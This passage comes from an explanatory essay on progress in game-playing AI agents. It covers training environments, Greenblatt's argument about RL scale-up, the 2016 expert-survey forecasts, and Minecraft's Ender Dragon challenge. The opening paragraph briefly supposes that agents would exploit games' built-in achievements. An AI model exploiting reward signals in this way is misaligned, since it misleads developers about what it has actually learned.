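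A sudden leap is still possible because once an agent succeeds in a few attempts out of 100, it gets regular feedback and can improve quickly. Games' built-in achievements could help an agent reach that success rate, though agents would probably find ways to exploit some of them.

Agents have sometimes failed to learn enough even when a suitable environment was available. Researchers had an accurate simulator of Go for decades before AlphaGo. Montezuma's Revenge was freely available while agents scored zero on it, and agents struggled with NetHack and Craftax even though both run fast enough for billions of training steps.

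Supporters can reply that an agent needs variety, which no single game provides. OpenAI Five played the equivalent of tens of thousands of years, but always the same game. But variety is hard to measure. XLand had some 10³⁴ tasks, yet researchers tested its agents only on goals written in the same small language.

Most environments, however complex, may reward narrow skill, with only rare ones pushing a learner toward general ability. Systems learned to win at chess, Go and StarCraft without learning much else, because training rewards whatever is enough for the task. People had once thought that playing chess well would require general intelligence, and later had similar hopes for the other two games.

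Human evolution shows that at least one environment can produce general intelligence. It is weak evidence about how common such environments are, because only beings whose ancestors lived in one could ask the question. No one knows which features mattered, but candidates include life in large groups, hands that can use tools, and a long childhood.

Language models make this doubt less convincing. Training them to predict ordinary text produced broader ability than any game had, even though nobody had designed the text to teach it. But if agents do need a special environment, the proposal to "build more environments" would depend on first solving a research problem, because nobody would know which ones to build.

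### Better environments and the existing trend

*Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), an essay by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, accepts that better environments will help but argues they probably won't cause a sudden leap. It responds to people who thought AI companies had so far used poor environments and would progress much faster once they had good ones.

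Greenblatt answers that the existing trend already includes such improvements. He thinks better environments produced a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. In his account, a steady trend is the sum of many hard-won advances, each of which can seem like a breakthrough to the people working on it, and progress would slow without new ones. Better environments may therefore be necessary just to maintain the usual rate of progress.

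One objection Greenblatt considers is that companies have only just begun to take environments seriously. He replies that the staff and money they move to environments will come from other work that was probably almost as useful. Environments would have to be a much better use of resources than everything else to break the trend, and he saw little public evidence that they were.

Models may soon build their own environments. Greenblatt expects this to happen gradually, with models first helping engineers and later working mostly alone. He guesses that engineers need a few days to make a good new class of environments, so a model would have to complete day-long tasks with at least 80% reliability, which he thought might be about three years away. GPT-6 Astra has since written its own software for playing World of Warcraft, but connecting a model to a game is easier than designing thousands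 of tasks with reliable scoring.

Companies may also be wasting computing power on badly run training. Greenblatt thinks they always will to some extent, because they keep moving to larger systems before they have mastered the old ones. He estimates that even if fixing the mistakes helped as much as quadrupling computing power, it would add only about half a year of progress.

The essay also suggests that money need not be the obstacle. A large company could reasonably spend $1 billion on environments, which would buy 10 million at $100 each or 100,000 at $10,000 each. Computing power for training on one hard software task might cost $10 to $1,000, so it makes sense to spend a similar amount on creating the task. A budget of $1 billion would also allow about $6,700 per game for adding automatic scoring to the Steam catalogue.

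Greenblatt doesn't rule out a real break in the trend. He counts perhaps two in about 20 years: deep learning at scale, beginning with the image classifier AlexNet, and generative pretraining, beginning with GPT-1. That suggests one per decade, though he would also accept one every seven years or every 20. If breakthroughs arrive at random at a constant rate λ per year, the chance of at least one within t years is

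1 − e^(−λt).

| Average time between breakthroughs | Chance of at least one in three years |
|---|---|
| 7 years | 35% |
| 10 years | 26% |
| 20 years | 14% |

These figures mean that even if the fundamental research position is right, finding the new idea need not take decades. They are rough because they are estimated from only two events. The next breakthrough in AI also might not help game-playing agents, or a smaller discovery might be enough for them.

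Greenblatt's trend covers how well AI systems handle software tasks. Nobody has shown as steady a trend for play from the screen, where companies have invested much less. His argument about shifting resources also concerns overall progress, so a neglected area could still improve suddenly when a company moves people into it. The argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that new environments will suddenly accelerate AI as a whole, but less reason to doubt that they could quickly improve agents in open worlds.

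### The case for fundamental research

The opposing argument is that current methods lack something agents need to cope with new domains. Agents' successes in open worlds have relied on human data, hand-written milestones or an easier interface, often more than one of these, and new domains may offer none of them. Agents also can't yet keep learning over long periods without forgetting what they already know.

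The claim about help is largely correct, from DreamerV3's milestones and simplified controls to Mirror's hand-written planner and the Argon team's Mineflayer library.

People don't start from nothing either. Fan and colleagues argued in 2022 that learning everything by trial and error in a complex world would be extremely inefficient, and that agents should learn from videos, tutorials and forums, as people do. If agents may use human knowledge, the important question is whether someone has to prepare it again for each task. A company can train a language model once and use it in many games, whereas Mirror's list of 16 sub-goals works only for getting a diamond in Minecraft.

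Agents may still have some help in new domains. Lumine carried skills from one role-playing game to two others. After practising eight Minecraft tasks, GROW improved on hundreds more. Language models can also write rewards and judge attempts, so a new task doesn't always need a new hand-written score. Newer models also improved rapidly on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Barnett and colleagues predicted this kind of rapid adaptation, though it isn't clear from the scores whether more varied training caused it.

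None of these tests combined unfamiliar rules, chains of steps as long as those in Minecraft, and precise control at normal speed. They also took place in games, where an agent can restart after a mistake. The argument from new domains is weaker than it was in 2022, but the hardest case has not been tested.

The third part of the argument concerns continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills over a long period without losing old ones. Fan and colleagues observed that training algorithms stop making progress once they have converged in a narrow environment. When training continues, a network can forget earlier skills, as agents did in NetHack and in Video PreTraining. Google DeepMind still listed this among its research challenges in August 2026. Silver and Sutton want agents that learn throughout their lives, which would require much more than today's methods for limiting forgetting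 have been shown to do.

Defenders of focused effort can answer that an agent can store some of what it learns outside its network. Voyager avoided forgetting by saving its programs, and Tom's Hardware reports that the Argon team kept 42 helper functions available from one program to the next. A person can also read and correct stored code.

This works well for facts and procedures, but probably less well for physical skill. A note can remind an agent to aim ahead of a running deer, but can't give it the control to do so. To improve that control, developers can retrain the network on the agent's accumulated experience, as the SIMA 2 team did over several rounds. Retraining is a known method, but nobody has shown that it keeps working over hundreds of rounds and many different games. The target described above requires less, since an agent could learn one unfamiliar game from perhaps ten hours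 of play held in its memory.

Even if all three claims about help, new domains and continual learning are true, the conclusion doesn't follow directly, because they describe only what agents have done so far with the resources they had. In 2021, someone could have argued just as confidently that making a diamond pickaxe required a new idea, because three years of contests had failed to produce a learning agent that reliably got as far as iron. A year later, OpenAI trained an agent that made one, mainly by using far more data and practice.

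The theory of exploration also limits what a new idea could do. Worst-case results, like those of Du and colleagues, apply to every algorithm, including those not yet invented. If a task hides one reward among exponentially many possibilities, no discovery will make blind search efficient. A better algorithm can help only by exploiting structure in the world or by making better use of knowledge from elsewhere. Silver's new company is betting that experience alone can supply enough of that knowledge.

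### What researchers expected of game-playing AI

Old forecasts can help test both positions. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 they contacted, 352 replied in May and June 2016. They asked when AI would reach 32 milestones, several of them in video games, and assigned each milestone to a random group of at least 24 respondents. Respondents expected 20 of the 32 to become feasible within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026.

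According to AI Impacts' *Atari early* (2020), the survey defined a task as feasible if a top lab with ample resources could do it in under a year, whether or not any lab wanted to. This is close to a definition of focused effort. It also means that a milestone can be feasible but still unreached because no such lab has tried.

Progress in Atari was probably faster than expected. The milestone was to outperform professional game testers on all Atari games without game-specific knowledge. The median forecasts were a 10% chance by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026. In April 2020, *Atari early* judged the task more likely than not to be feasible already, mainly because DeepMind's Agent57 had succeeded on the standard set of 57 games. There are hundreds of Atari games, so this judgment depends on a guess that the same approach would work on the rest. Agent57 learned by RL from game scores, so in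 this case the method was also the expected one.

Progress on Angry Birds was slower than expected. Players use a catapult to knock down towers of blocks, and the milestone was to play new levels better than the best people. Researchers gave this a 50% chance within four years, by 2020. It hadn't happened by then, even though, as *Atari early* notes, the website of the annual Angry Birds AI contest cited the survey as a reason to do better. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) still listed the milestone as unmet and pointed out that academic labs, which usually have less computing power, had won the contest in most years.

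Angry Birds has a much shorter horizon than Minecraft, and its score is easy to read, so the missed forecast is weak evidence of a fundamental obstacle. A well-funded lab might have reached the milestone in a year, or might have found it surprisingly hard. Without such an attempt, we can't tell whether the milestone was as achievable as the forecast claimed.

AlphaStar came close to meeting the StarCraft milestone. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports a later survey, defines the milestone as beating the best human players at least half the time, given only a video of the screen. *Forecasting AI Progress* places AlphaStar in the top 0.15% of players on the European server, or roughly the top 1,000, but notes that it didn't beat the very best. The paper also wrongly says that AlphaStar used video input, when the agent actually received a structured list of units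 and an overview map. AlphaStar therefore met neither condition. Combining human replays with RL was a natural choice, but it solved an easier version of the problem than the survey had described.

The later survey also asked when AI would match a human novice at any new computer game in less than ten minutes. This milestone is the closest to the target described above, though a person can learn little of a game like Minecraft in ten minutes. SIMA 2's first attempts at ASKA suggest that agents are approaching beginners' level in some unfamiliar games, but reaching it in any new game is a much higher standard.

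Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked all 32 milestones six and a half years after the survey. He judged that AI had publicly reached 10, with a plausible range of 7 to 15, while the forecasts implied about 9. His measure of accuracy was the Brier score,

B = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

where fᵢ is the forecast probability and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.19. After readers' comments changed his mind about StarCraft and one other milestone, Levermore apparently revised this to 0.21. In that version, the score would have been 0.26 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected it 1.5 times sooner.

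So the forecasts were somewhat better than chance overall, and they gave some indication of which areas would move fastest. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the milestones at random in his original scoring, the score worsened to 0.31. But he found that AI had progressed faster than expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in game playing and robotics. He marked StarCraft, Angry Birds and two Atari milestones as unmet, along with matching a novice at an unfamiliar game. He judged Atari more strictly than AI Impacts did, so the tally depends on who does the scoring.

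The slower progress in games fits the fundamental research position, since acting in a changing world may be harder in some way researchers hadn't appreciated. It fits the focused effort position just as well, because companies moved their money to language models during those years. The survey results don't establish which explanation is right, but they do show that specialists in 2016 were too optimistic about games, even when they imagined a well-resourced lab doing the work.

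### The Ender Dragon as a moonshot

In 2022 Fan and colleagues put killing the Ender Dragon in its own category in their suite of Minecraft tasks and called it a "moonshot". They thought it might take an ordinary player many days and an agent hundreds of thousands of steps. The MineDojo project's software page, *Building Open-Ended Embodied Agents with Internet-Scale Knowledge*, called the task "a grand challenge for AI".

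MineDojo doesn't predict when an agent will succeed, so nobody can score its description as a forecast. Its *Benchmarking Suite* does set a limit of 115,200 steps, which is eight hours at four actions a second, based on an estimate that people need about that long. In 2026, the Argon team took more than three times as long, even with four players. The Claude Opus 5 agent, which had ready-made tools, finished in less than half the time allowed.

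Neither result met MineDojo's conditions for the task. In MineDojo, the agent observes the game mainly through the screen image and chooses basic actions such as moving, attacking and placing a block, although crafting takes only one action. GPT-6 Astra came closer to these conditions in its attempt with basic actions and stored images, but it didn't kill the dragon.

Fan and colleagues expected part of this method. They argued that a capable agent would need an environment with a wide range of goals, a large store of human knowledge, and a flexible design that could follow written instructions and learn from that knowledge. They also suggested training language models on Minecraft forum posts to write plans. They were right about the value of human knowledge and about language models as planners. But their own experiments used RL with a reward learned from video, and they hoped for an agent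 with one set of controls for every task. They didn't propose that agents write their own programs to play the game.

Their suite also includes hints generated by GPT-3 for many of the tasks, which are a small sample of language models' knowledge at the time. The hints for the dragon task were to build a portal to the Nether, look for the dragon there and follow the Endermen to it. But the dragon lives in a different dimension, and Endermen don't lead anyone to it. There is also nothing in the hints about the stronghold or the Eyes of Ender. A planner that relied on GPT-3 would have sent its agent to the wrong place.

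By 2026 general-purpose models could describe the route to the dragon and write working programs to follow it. That improvement came mostly from work on language models, so the dragon was defeated through a focused effort with a different goal. Part of the method had already been published in 2022. Another part, large-scale RL on reasoning and programming tasks, came later, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it was a new idea or an obvious next step.

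Agents that play from the screen gained much less from four years of the same investment. The SIMA 2 paper found that Gemini's general knowledge wasn't enough for it to use a keyboard and mouse.
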